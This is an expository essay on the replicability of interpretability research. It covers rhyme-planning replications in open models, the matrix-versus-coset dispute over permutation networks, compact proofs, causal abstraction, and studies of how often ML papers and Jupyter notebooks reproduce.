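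Each combination had a single effective position, so the first claim held. But in six of the seven this was the final token of the prompt, and in the other it was the token before that. Steering at a newline did nothing. At the final token, the probability of the injected word rose from almost zero to 0.48 in Gemma and 0.85 in Llama, while in the Qwen3 models it never passed 0.01. Jacopin also reanalysed 444 pairings of a prompt with an injected word. Steering had a detectable effect in 247 of them, always largest at the final token.

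The model computes its next word at the final token, so anything added there has a short path to the output. Random features also usually had their largest effect there, though it was far smaller. In Gemma, no random feature raised the probability of its own top word above 0.000004. The location of the peak effect is therefore weak evidence about where a model selects its rhyme.

Jacopin tested the third claim by checking every active feature at the newlines. Features pointing to the upcoming rhyme were no more common there than in the middle of a line.

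### Giving the model a whole line to write

A prompt that stops just before the rhyme leaves the model nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore cut the poems off at the newline after the third line, steered the models at that point, and let them write the fourth line. Four combinations of model and cross-layer transcoder produced 8,640 lines, a quarter of them without steering.

The steering had a strong effect, but on the wrong word. In Gemma with its smaller CLT, 703 of 720 steered lines began with "around", compared with none of the unsteered lines. A typical result was "Around the town, she went about", which still rhymes with the original third line.

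Whether steering changed the rhyme depends on which lines are counted. In the same Gemma runs, the number of lines ending in the "around" rhyme group rose from 21 of 720 without steering to 38 with it. But some of those lines repeated the inserted word. After Jacopin excluded every line containing "around", the count fell from 17 to 0. Jacopin chose this stricter rule after seeing the data, but even the looser rule gives a rate of 5%, far below the 70% that Lindsey and colleagues reported for Claude.

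All these tests could have failed because Jacopin steered with the wrong features. Activation patching avoids this problem because it needs no transcoder. Jacopin took pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, where the rhymes differed. Jacopin then copied the newline's whole residual stream, at every layer, from one poem to the other, which should carry over any plan stored there. Only 11 of 1,260 lines took the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that could be due to chance ($p = 0.12$).

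The effect could not have reached all 1,260 lines, because Gemma rhymed with the third line in only 28% of unpatched cases. A complete transfer would have moved about 350 lines, still far more than 11, so the newline carries little or none of the rhyme in this model. Jacopin could run this test only on Gemma, since Llama rarely rhymed on these prompts.

### Why this limits the claim without refuting it

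Jacopin estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is between 100 and 1,000 times larger than these models. A small model might improvise on a task that a large model would plan for.

The CLTs are smaller too. Jacopin describes them as up to 2,000 times narrower than Anthropic's, but this figure seems to compare Anthropic's total number of features with the number in one layer. In total, they have roughly 12 to 70 times fewer features.

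The two studies also found their features in different ways. Lindsey and colleagues started from a finished line and traced back what had influenced it, which led them to features active at the newline. Jacopin had no tool for graphing these influences with these CLTs, and instead searched for features whose output directions matched rhyming words. That search favours features that make the model produce a word immediately. In all seven combinations, the chosen features were inactive at the final token, where they would be expected to act. "Suppressing" an inactive feature just subtracts its direction, so the intervention differed from the original even though the procedure looked the same.

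For Gemma 2 2B, the patching test answers the objection about features, but it can't answer the one about size. Jacopin therefore writes that the newline claims were "not recovered" rather than "refuted".

### Looking in larger open models

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using a much simpler method. They averaged a model's activations over lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added 1.5 times the difference to the activations at a single token. This changed the rhyme in every model when applied at the last word of the first line, but at the newline it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

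Success at the last word doesn't by itself show planning, because an improvising model would also use that word to choose a rhyme. Maar and colleagues tested the words in between. They deleted the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. If the second line had been written to lead to "trick", the model should produce "trick" or a rhyme for it more often than chance. All 23 models did so. They conclude that models with as few as one billion parameters do some planning.

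Hanna and Ameisen are more cautious about rhymes in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). They first tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on an easier task. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" before "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model did this reliably. Features for "accountant" were active before the article was written. Setting features like these to zero made correct uses of "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five helped models that had failed.

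In couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found little of the planning reported for Claude. Steering the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the rhyme in about 40% of cases in the larger models. But the middle of the new line made the new rhyme no more likely than the middle of the original line did. Their evidence that planning grows with scale is therefore strongest for planning one or two words ahead.

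Hanna and Ameisen's disagreement with Maar and colleagues may come from differences in their tests. Maar and colleagues hid the first line, so only the words in between could point to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in view and kept steering, which could have masked a small contribution from the words in between.

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot prompt itself to Gemma 2 2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step, so the researchers classed this as improvisation. The model did seem to plan on some programming tasks.

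Ma and Rui (2026) make the most direct comparison across model sizes in *Where's the Plan?*. They patched 14 open models with up to 70 billion parameters, copying in activations at the newline from a poem with a different rhyme. The table shows the results of patching all layers at once, along with those of Jacopin's similar test.

| Model | Study | Lines that took the other rhyme |
|---|---|---|
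| Gemma 2 2B | Jacopin | 0.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Ma and Rui | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Ma and Rui | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | Ma and Rui | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Ma and Rui | 2% |

At least one open model uses the newline in the way Lindsey and colleagues described. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma 3 27B to five attention heads that carry information from the rhyming word to the newline. They used only five pairs of prompts, but steering supported the same conclusion, and Maar and colleagues had singled out the same model with different data.

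Size can't be the whole explanation, since a 70-billion-parameter Llama shows no such effect and Gemma 2 9B does. Ma and Rui could also read the coming rhyme from the newline activations of the largest Qwen3 and Llama models, even though changing those activations had no effect. So finding a rhyme at the newline doesn't show that a model uses it. Lindsey and colleagues did intervene on Claude, and the Gemma result makes their claim more plausible, but no experiment on Gemma can confirm what happens inside Claude.

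### How much the settings moved the result

Jacopin also measured how much the missing details could change the outcome, and found that the best steering strength varied 25-fold, from 1 in one Qwen3 combination to 25 in Gemma and Llama. Even if Anthropic had published the strength it used, that value might not have suited another model.

The choice of injected feature mattered more. In one Qwen3 combination, Jacopin replaced the top feature for a rhyme group with the one closest to the target word, "myself". This increased the effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the baseline probability. Reporting only the ratio would make a weak effect look enormous. The baseline was so low that the larger figure still meant a probability of only 0.009, which would hardly ever change the text.

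Simple multipliers have a similar problem. When Jacopin tried the method of Maar and colleagues on three models, the steering vectors ranged in length from 4 in Llama 3.2 1B to 116 in Gemma 2 2B, so multiplying each by 1.5 pushes the models by very different amounts.

Some of the trouble came from Jacopin's own code. The first version of Jacopin's earlier paper, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), claimed to have replicated the planning site in Gemma and Llama, but it used that name for the final token. A July 2026 correction acknowledged that the newline has no effect in these models.

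The same correction reports that a hook was in the wrong place. The CLT takes as input the residual stream before the MLP block, but an analysis in the accompanying code read it after the block. As a result, three rhyme features in Gemma appeared to be active at the final token, with values of 0.98, 0.25 and 0.36. With the hook correctly placed, all three were exactly zero. Jacopin's earlier check missed the error because it looked at the features' output directions, which were correct. The error showed up when Jacopin used the CLT to reconstruct the MLP block's output. With the correct input, the reconstruction had a cosine similarity of 0.945 with the real output, and with the wrong input it was worse than predicting zero. The steering results didn't depend on the faulty analysis.

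Two other problems were just as easy to miss. On Qwen3, a wrong assumption about the beginning-of-sequence token made the code measure the probability of "self" instead of "myself". After changes to the software that runs the models, a headline probability fell from 0.777 to 0.687 with identical weights. A reader who got 0.687 from a reimplementation would naturally suspect their own code. Outsiders can investigate such a gap because Jacopin's models, code and saved results are public, but they can't do the same for the 70% reported for Claude.

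### Rebuilding the method

Other groups have rebuilt the circuit tracing method. A joint 2025 report by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, describes three implementations. Participants in an Anthropic fellowship released a library called Circuit Tracer, EleutherAI released one called Attribute, and Goodfire wrote its own for internal use. The method was therefore described well enough for others to build it, although several people who worked on the original also co-wrote the report.

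These tools recovered many of the original findings in much smaller models, including two-step recall. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates features for Texas and then features for saying "Austin". It also has a shortcut directly from Dallas to "Austin". Gemma 2 2B shows both routes too.

The joint report also lists weaknesses that remain after a successful rebuild. A graph explains one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds in general. In many graphs, too much of the computation ends up in "error nodes", which hold whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The transcoder can also split a structure that other methods find intact. For example, other researchers have evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix when adding, while attribution graphs of the same task show a collection of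 lookup tables.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested the method on a task whose mechanism had already been published. GPT-2 small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, and in 2023 Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien traced this ability to MLP neurons that favour years above the starting one. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used a new CLT with 589,824 features and found some that promote larger numbers, without the original study's laborious experiments.

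But the picture was less tidy than the published one. Some features promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so they would favour 62 even after 90. Another contributed only when the starting year was 11. One promoted even numbers after odd ones, which has no obvious use in the task. Goodfire chose the features from a single prompt, and using many prompts might have removed some of the oddities. A CLT may also divide one general mechanism into many special cases. Either way, a graph that looks like a list of special cases is weak evidence that the model works that way.

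### A finding that carried over

Findings that don't need a private transcoder are easier to test elsewhere. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers added a direction for a concept, such as text in capitals, to Claude's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected "thought". At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms.

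*Latent Introspection* (2026) reproduces the core result in Qwen-32B, an open model, and finds similar signals in two larger ones. The researchers steered the model only while it processed the first turn of the conversation, so the steering could not act directly on a later answer. By default, Qwen's written answers denied that anything had happened, and someone who looked only at those answers could have reported a failed replication. But the logits shifted when a concept had been injected, and they carried up to 1.66 bits of information about which of nine concepts it was. Perfect identification would give 3.17 bits if the concepts were equally likely.

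Researchers still disagree about what the detection means. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald also reproduced concept injection in open models and examined a less striking explanation. Steering changes which words the model predicts, so the model may assign low probability to the ordinary text of the conversation. It could then report that something is wrong without direct access to its own activations.

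## What can a mathematical specification settle?

Researchers can have a model's weights and still disagree about what they do. Two ICML papers studied the same kind of tiny network on the same task. Both teams could inspect every weight and test every possible input, yet they reported different algorithms.

The network receives two permutations, or reorderings, of five items and learns to output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying one after the other. Five items have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the experiment and concluded that the network sorts permutations into sets called cosets.

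### Groups, matrices and cosets

Three items have six permutations. Doing one permutation and then another always gives one of the six. One permutation changes nothing, and each has an inverse among the six that undoes it. A collection of operations with these properties is a group. The product $ab$ means doing $b$, then $a$.

A representation assigns a matrix to each member of a group, so that multiplying the matrices of two members gives the matrix of their combination. For example, if three items sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, every permutation of them is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which we can write as a 2×2 matrix.

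Cosets are built from smaller groups inside the main one. Two of the six permutations leave item 1 where it is, and these two form a group. Combining each of them with the same permutation gives a coset. The cosets sort the six permutations either by where item 1 ends up or by which item ends up in place 1, depending on which side that permutation goes.

### Two algorithms with the same output

Chughtai and colleagues proposed three steps:

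1. The network turns the inputs $a$ and $b$ into matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. It multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$.
3. It scores every candidate answer $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$, where $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$.

If $c$ is the right answer, $abc^{-1}$ changes nothing, and its matrix has the largest possible trace. For the triangle, the right answer scores 2. Three wrong answers make $abc^{-1}$ a reflection and score 0, and the other two make it a rotation and score −1.

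Stander and colleagues proposed that the network instead checks where individual items go. Suppose it needs to know whether $ab$ sends item 1 to place 3. The permutation $b$ moves item 1 to some place $p$, and $a$ moves whatever is in some place $q$ to place 3. The product sends item 1 to place 3 exactly when $p$ and $q$ are the same. Two neurons can test this if the network gives places 1, 2 and 3 the values 1, 0 and −1:

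| $p$ | $q$ | Value of $q$ minus value of $p$ | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

The second neuron uses the opposite sign because ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. If either neuron is active, $ab$ doesn't send item 1 to place 3, and the network lowers the score of every permutation that does. With five items, 25 such checks are enough to identify any permutation.

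These algorithms can give identical outputs in the three-item case, even though they sound different. Suppose a candidate loses one point for each failed check, and so for each item it sends to the wrong place. The right answer scores 0, three others score −2 and the last two score −3. These scores are the triangle's traces minus 2. As with centring the unembedding, subtracting the same number from every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the network's answers can't show which algorithm it uses.

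### The evidence for each

Chughtai and colleagues compared the logits of their main network with the traces of each representation. The correlation was 0.767 for the five-item version of the triangle and 0.509 for a representation that records only whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps. Together, the two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits. The researchers also reported finding the matrices in the weights and the products of those matrices in the hidden layer.

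Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five items and 100 on permutations of six. By their measure, over 99% of neurons responded similarly to permutations in the same coset, and most responded almost constantly within a coset. Removing the few neurons without this property left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-item networks. They found no sign of stored matrices or matrix multiplication, except for the odd-or-even representation, whose matrices are single numbers. Much as in the three-item example, they explained the correlation with traces by a count of the cosets that the candidate and the right answer share.

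Stander and colleagues also intervened on the networks. They found that replacing ReLU with the absolute value improved performance, and wrote that the matrix account doesn't predict this. The result seemed especially favourable to cosets because the pair of neurons in the table needs both signs to work, and a single neuron with an absolute value could replace the pair.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are the trivial group and itself, so the coset algorithm can't work on it.

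| Intervention | Accuracy, permutations of five items | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two input embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Flip the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Flip the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Absolute value instead of ReLU | 100% | 99.88% |

The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but a network that passes them is only weak evidence for it, because networks that can't be using cosets also pass.

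### How the accounts fit together

Wu and colleagues found structure that both earlier teams had missed. In the three-item example, the matrices move the triangle's corners onto one another. For five items, the triangle's counterpart is five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and Wu and colleagues found sets of such points in the trained weights.

A neuron's response to a permutation $g$ has the form $a^\top \rho(g)\, b$, where $b$ is one of the points and $a$ is now a fixed direction rather than a permutation. The matrix $\rho(g)$ moves the point, and the response is how far the result lies along $a$. This response is a weighted sum of the matrix's entries, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. It is also constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had observed, because it depends only on where the point goes. Both teams had correctly described part of what the neurons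 do, and Wu and colleagues prove that any response with both properties must have this form.

Neither had fully explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues treated the matrix multiplication as a black box. The coset account didn't say which values the cosets should get, and it left out a bias term that was present in the trained networks. Wu and colleagues give the whole calculation for inputs $x$ and $y$ and a candidate answer $z$:

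$$f(z \mid x, y) = -\sum_{b,\,b'} b^\top \rho(z)\, b'\; \text{ReLU}\left[b^\top \rho(x)\, a - a^\top \rho(y)\, b'\right]$$

The sum runs over all pairs of points in the set. The formula explains why, as the first paper found, networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. The smallest set has five points for the common representation and ten for the rare one, so covering all pairs takes at least 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. Wu and colleagues' networks had 128.

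### From explanation to proof

The third account could be as incomplete as the first two, so Wu and colleagues tested it with a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). Anyone can prove a small network's accuracy by running it on every input, without understanding how it works. A good explanation should allow a proof that takes less computation. The method turns the explanation into a program that reads the weights and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound is valid even if the explanation is wrong, but it will be weak.

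For the permutation networks, the program works as follows:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates the margin by which the right answer beats the runner-up in the idealised network.
3. It calculates how far the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones, in the worst case.
4. It counts the inputs for which the margin is larger than the possible difference.

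If the margin is 5 and the real logits can reduce it by at most 3, the real network must be right. If they could reduce it by 6, the program has to count the input as wrong, even if the network gets it right.

In Wu and colleagues' formula, the score depends only on $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$. Because of this symmetry, the margin is the same for all 14,400 pairs of inputs, so running the idealised network on one pair gives the margin for every pair.

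Wu and colleagues applied this to 100 networks trained on permutations of five items. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them. It took 0.75 seconds on average, excluding the time spent finding the explanation, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. The average guarantee was only 50.4%, because about half the networks got a bound of roughly zero. They found that many of those networks didn't fit the explanation. For example, some used different directions $a$ for different pairs of points. Among the 55 networks that did fit, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

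The share of networks that didn't fit was 48% for permutations of four items and 78% for the even permutations of five. Every network examined had the properties that the two earlier papers described, so those properties can't fully explain how the networks work.

The coset account gave a bound of 0% for every network, even when Wu and colleagues trained versions without the missing bias term. They don't describe a separate program for the matrix account, which gives too little detail about the multiplication step to provide an obvious shortcut. The zero doesn't refute the coset account, because the bound also depends on how Wu and colleagues turned an informal description into a calculation, and they acknowledge that their worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary.

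Gross and colleagues' experiments show how much this translation matters. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. In their explanation, the attention head attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
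|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoid checking every combination of three numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Same, without one algebraic trick for bounding sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The proofs in the last two rows need about the same amount of computation and rely on the same account of the network, but the guarantee is half as large without the trick. A bound therefore depends on the proof writer's skill as well as on the quality of the explanation.

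*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to assess any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity. In practice, the method works poorly when there is noise, meaning small parts of the weights that no explanation covers. For example, a hundred errors of 0.1, each equally likely to push a logit up or down, would typically add up to about 1, but a proof must allow for a total of 10. With a margin of 5, the network would almost always be right and the proof would still fail. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, the worst-case error for the product was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless.

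### What "the network implements this algorithm" means

Compact proofs test an explanation by what it implies about a network's accuracy. Causal abstraction instead defines what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern published the underlying definitions in 2019, and Atticus Geiger and colleagues adapted them to neural networks.

Take a task with two pairs of letters, where the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One possible algorithm first works out whether the left pair matches. For A A B C, the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the answer is "no". For D E F F, the left pair doesn't match. If a researcher is right that certain activations store the result for the left pair, copying them from a run on D E F F into a run on A A B C should change the answer to "yes", because the network would then treat both pairs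 as not matching.

In general, suppose that activations $h$ store the algorithm's variable $v$. For every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$, the network $N$ and the algorithm $A$ should then agree:

$$\text{answer}_N\bigl(x,\; h \leftarrow h(x')\bigr) = \text{answer}_A\bigl(x,\; v \leftarrow v(x')\bigr)$$

The arrow means replacing a value from the run on $x$ with the one from the run on $x'$. Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of tests in which the two answers agree.

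A variable may be spread over many neurons, so Geiger and colleagues search for a map that transforms the activations into new coordinates, swap some of the coordinates, and transform the result back. They allow only linear maps, but the general definition doesn't require the map to be linear.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a restriction the definition rules out almost nothing. Under fairly mild conditions, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm that solve the same task. The main conditions are that every layer preserves enough information to identify the input and that every answer remains reachable from every layer. In effect, a sufficiently powerful map can read the input from the activations, run the algorithm itself and choose new activations that produce the required answer.

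The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained flexible maps and tested them on held-out examples. On the indirect object identification task, these maps produced 100% agreement between a simple algorithm and Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. With linear maps, the largest Pythia model tested came close to perfect agreement only after full training.

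The choice of map can also change where a variable appears to be. In a small network for a version of the letter task, linear maps worked much worse in the third layer than in earlier layers, which suggests the variable is easier to find earlier. With flexible maps, the difference between layers disappeared. Restricting the search to linear maps makes the test informative again, but only if the network stores the variable linearly. There is growing evidence that some information isn't stored that way. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

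### Many explanations that all pass

Even with stricter maps, several explanations can pass the same test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counted these explanations in networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways. A network could check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or check for each of the two acceptable combinations separately.

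Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in this network that gave the right answer every time. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates. They then started from two candidate algorithms and found that both could be mapped onto the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, in 159 ways in total.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number, but the decline levelled off after four tasks.

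XOR has only four distinct inputs, apart from the noise added to them, and a circuit passed if it gave the same true-or-false answers as the network. Matching the network's exact outputs would be harder and might rule out many of the candidate circuits. A language model also receives far more varied inputs. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might shrink in larger models, but argue that someone would have to show this.

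It is also unclear how many of these explanations really conflict. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The matrix and coset accounts would also have been incompatible by that standard, but Wu and colleagues showed that the two accounts' main observations are consistent with each other. For someone who only wants to predict or control a network, any explanation that lets them do so reliably may be enough.

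Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose that authors state their "identification assumptions", a term borrowed from economics for what would have to be true for their evidence to support their explanation. In activation patching, one assumption is that the patch doesn't switch on a pathway that is normally inactive. For sparse autoencoders, one is that training recovers the model's own features rather than one of many possible sets, which is doubtful given how much the features change with the random seed. Lin and Liu want every paper that makes a causal claim to list its assumptions, test at least one and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

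The coset dispute shows why this could help. Stander and colleagues' interventions support their account only if networks without cosets would respond differently. If the paper had listed that assumption, a reader might have thought sooner to try addition modulo 53.

Lin and Liu's evidence about current practice is weaker than their argument. None of the ten papers they examined had a dedicated section on identification assumptions, although six discussed assumptions in part. They chose the papers deliberately, and one person coded them. In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers from titles, abstracts and publication details, which can't show what the full texts contain. Lin and Liu also describe the IOI study as patching 10 attention heads, although its circuit has 26, so individual entries in the audit may need checking.

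### Precise, true and correctly coded

Mathematics is most useful for making a claim precise. Wu and colleagues' formula specifies the values and the bias, which "the network uses cosets" left open. But precise notation can still leave a choice to the reader, as the Shapley value does until someone defines what it means for a feature to be missing. Sutter and colleagues' theorem also shows that a precise claim can be true of almost every network, in which case we learn very little about any of them from it.

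Whether a precise claim is true of a particular network depends on the network's weights. Compact proofs can provide strong evidence for such a claim, but these two studies have provided it only for networks with one hidden layer of 64 to 256 neurons and for transformers with a single attention head. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, plus MLP blocks and LayerNorm, which Gross and colleagues' transformers lack. A tight bound also doesn't rule out a different explanation that would give an equally tight bound.

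Better automated theorem provers might find cleverer shortcuts, and the algebraic trick shows how valuable those can be. The provers would help less with noise that has no structure to exploit. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why small errors don't build up, and suggest settling for estimates of typical behaviour instead of worst-case guarantees.

A correct equation doesn't guarantee correct code, as ROME showed, and the program that calculates a proof's bound can have bugs too. Wu and colleagues' formal argument leaves out rounding errors, which occur in every real network.

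Once someone has found a discrepancy between a paper and its code, mathematics can show whether it matters. Geiger and colleagues' paper describes their linear map as a rotation, but Sutter and colleagues point out that the code in the pyvene library also allows reflections. Reversing the sign of one coordinate turns a reflection into a rotation, and swapping coordinates between two runs has the same effect whether or not the sign is reversed. The discrepancy is therefore harmless, but a reader could discover it only by looking at the code.

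## Which lets others verify a claim best: code, prose or mathematics?

Sutter and colleagues could tell that the discrepancy in pyvene was harmless because they had both the mathematics and the code. People who check a finding often have only one of these, or just a paragraph of prose. Several studies have measured how often checks succeed depending on which materials the checker has. Most of this evidence comes from machine learning in general, where the usual claim is that a new method scores well on a test, so it only partly applies to interpretability.

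### Working from the paper alone

Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, describes attempts to implement the methods of 255 papers without looking at the authors' code. The papers date from 1984 to 2017. Raff counted a paper as reproduced if the new code confirmed at least 75% of its claims, and succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%. Raff also recorded 26 features of each paper. Here are the success rates for some of them:

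| Feature | Papers | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Needed one reading | 45 | 100% |
| Needed two or three readings | 78 | 90% |
| Needed four or five readings | 57 | 58% |
| Needed six or more readings | 75 | 19% |
| No pseudocode | 79 | 73% |
| Pseudocode as a terse list of steps | 57 | 40% |
| Fuller pseudocode | 102 | 66% |
| Pseudocode close to real code | 17 | 82% |
| Mainly empirical | 80 | 83% |
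| Both empirical and theoretical | 91 | 71% |
| Mainly theoretical | 84 | 37% |

Readability had the strongest relationship with success, but the measure is partly circular. Raff defined it as the number of readings needed before the implementation seemed complete, and a paper that is hard to implement will get more readings.

Pseudocode, which sets out an algorithm like a program but in looser language, helped only when it was detailed. Papers with a terse list of steps did worse than papers with no pseudocode. Such lists often refer to other parts of the paper, so the reader has to go back and forth.

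The more equations a paper had per page, the less likely Raff was to reproduce it. Raff's tests suggest that this is because equations make a paper harder to read, rather than because difficult methods need more equations. Papers that needed one reading averaged 2.25 equations per page, compared with 3.6 to 3.9 in the other groups, while the difficulty of the algorithm had no significant link to the number of equations. But Raff's count doesn't separate equations that define what to compute from equations in a proof, and only the first kind helps an implementer. Some papers had too little mathematics. They gave a function to minimise but not its gradient, and when Raff derived the gradient, the results didn't match.

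Releasing code made no significant difference to whether Raff could reproduce a paper. Raff didn't read the code, so this only shows that authors who release code don't write noticeably more reproducible papers.

This is the study that Pineau and colleagues cite on the value of authors' help. Raff wrote to authors about only 50 papers, and reproduced 22 of the 26 whose authors replied and one of the 24 whose authors didn't. Going by the study's counts, Raff reproduced 68% of the other 205 papers. Raff often wrote to ask about unclear notation or a missing step, so the replies probably made it possible to reproduce papers that would otherwise have failed. If so, the authors knew something essential that they hadn't written down.

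All these figures depend on one person's skills. Many of the methods were also well known, because Raff was building a software library and began with common algorithms. One paper took four and a half years of intermittent work.

### Adding the authors' code and data

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) compared papers that came with different materials. They took the ten most-cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, and dropped eight that would have required new data or special hardware. They spent up to 40 hours on each of the remaining 22 and didn't contact the authors.

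| Authors shared | Papers | Fully reproduced | Partly reproduced | Failed | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Counting full and partial successes, they reproduced 86% of the papers with code and data and 33% of those with data only. If code made no difference and the same 11 papers would have succeeded regardless, there would be about a 3% chance that at least six of the seven papers with code were among them. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone, but authors who share code may differ in other ways from those who don't.

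"Fully reproduced" is also weaker than it sounds, because it covers only the experiments that the team finished. For one of the five full successes with code, they finished one experiment out of ten. They label that case a partial success in their table of individual papers, where several other labels also conflict with the totals. Checkers need more than one record of a result to resolve conflicts like this. Here, applying the team's written definitions to the percentages in the same table gives the totals above.

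Poorly documented code and missing version numbers were not associated with failure, but problems with the data were. In five papers the dataset available online differed from the one the authors had described, and in four the authors didn't explain how they had split the data for training and testing. The team reproduced none of these papers. With only 22 papers and 20 kinds of problem, no single pattern is reliable, but the link between data problems and failure fits the experience of interpretability researchers, for whom the choice of reference sentences in a mean ablation can decide the result.

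Gundersen and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which researchers ran shared code and could repeat only 25%, 26% and 32% of the work they selected. Gundersen's team reported a higher rate, probably in part because they had up to a working week per paper, wrote missing pieces themselves and counted partial successes.

### Why notebooks stop working

A notebook combines code, explanation and output, but it saves the output from when the author ran the cells, which may differ from what the visible cells would now produce. If one cell multiplies all activations by 10 and the author ran it twice, the saved result is for activations multiplied by 100, but anyone who runs the notebook from top to bottom will multiply them by 10. This problem, called hidden state, can also arise when the author edits or deletes a cell after running it.

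In *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks* (2019), Pimentel, Murta and colleagues tested how often such problems matter. They collected 1.4 million public notebooks from GitHub and tried to run 863,878 that used Python and had an unambiguous order of execution. They ran the cells in the order the author had used, which should make matching the saved output more likely. Of all the notebooks they tried, only 24.11% ran without errors and 4.03% gave the same results, so about one in six of those that ran matched their saved output. The blog post *1.4 Million Jupyter Notebooks* (2021) quotes their explanation that the most common causes of failure were missing dependencies (other software that the code needs), hidden state and out-of-order cells, and inaccessible data.

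Those notebooks came from every kind of public project. *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* (Samuel and Mietchen, 2024) covers only notebooks linked to research papers.

| Stage | Notebooks remaining |
|---|---|
| Found | 27,271 |
| Written in Python | 22,578 |
| Came with a standard list of dependencies | 15,817 |
| Everything on the list installed | 10,388 |
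| Ran without errors | 1,203 |
| Gave identical results | 879 |

The largest loss is between the fourth and fifth rows. In 6,588 cases, Python couldn't find or load a package even though all the listed dependencies had installed, so many of the lists were probably incomplete. Another 1,249 notebooks stopped because of a missing file or a similar error. Only 390 stopped at an undefined variable, which a deleted cell can cause. However, a notebook that stops at a missing package never reaches its later errors, so the counts may understate how common hidden state is.

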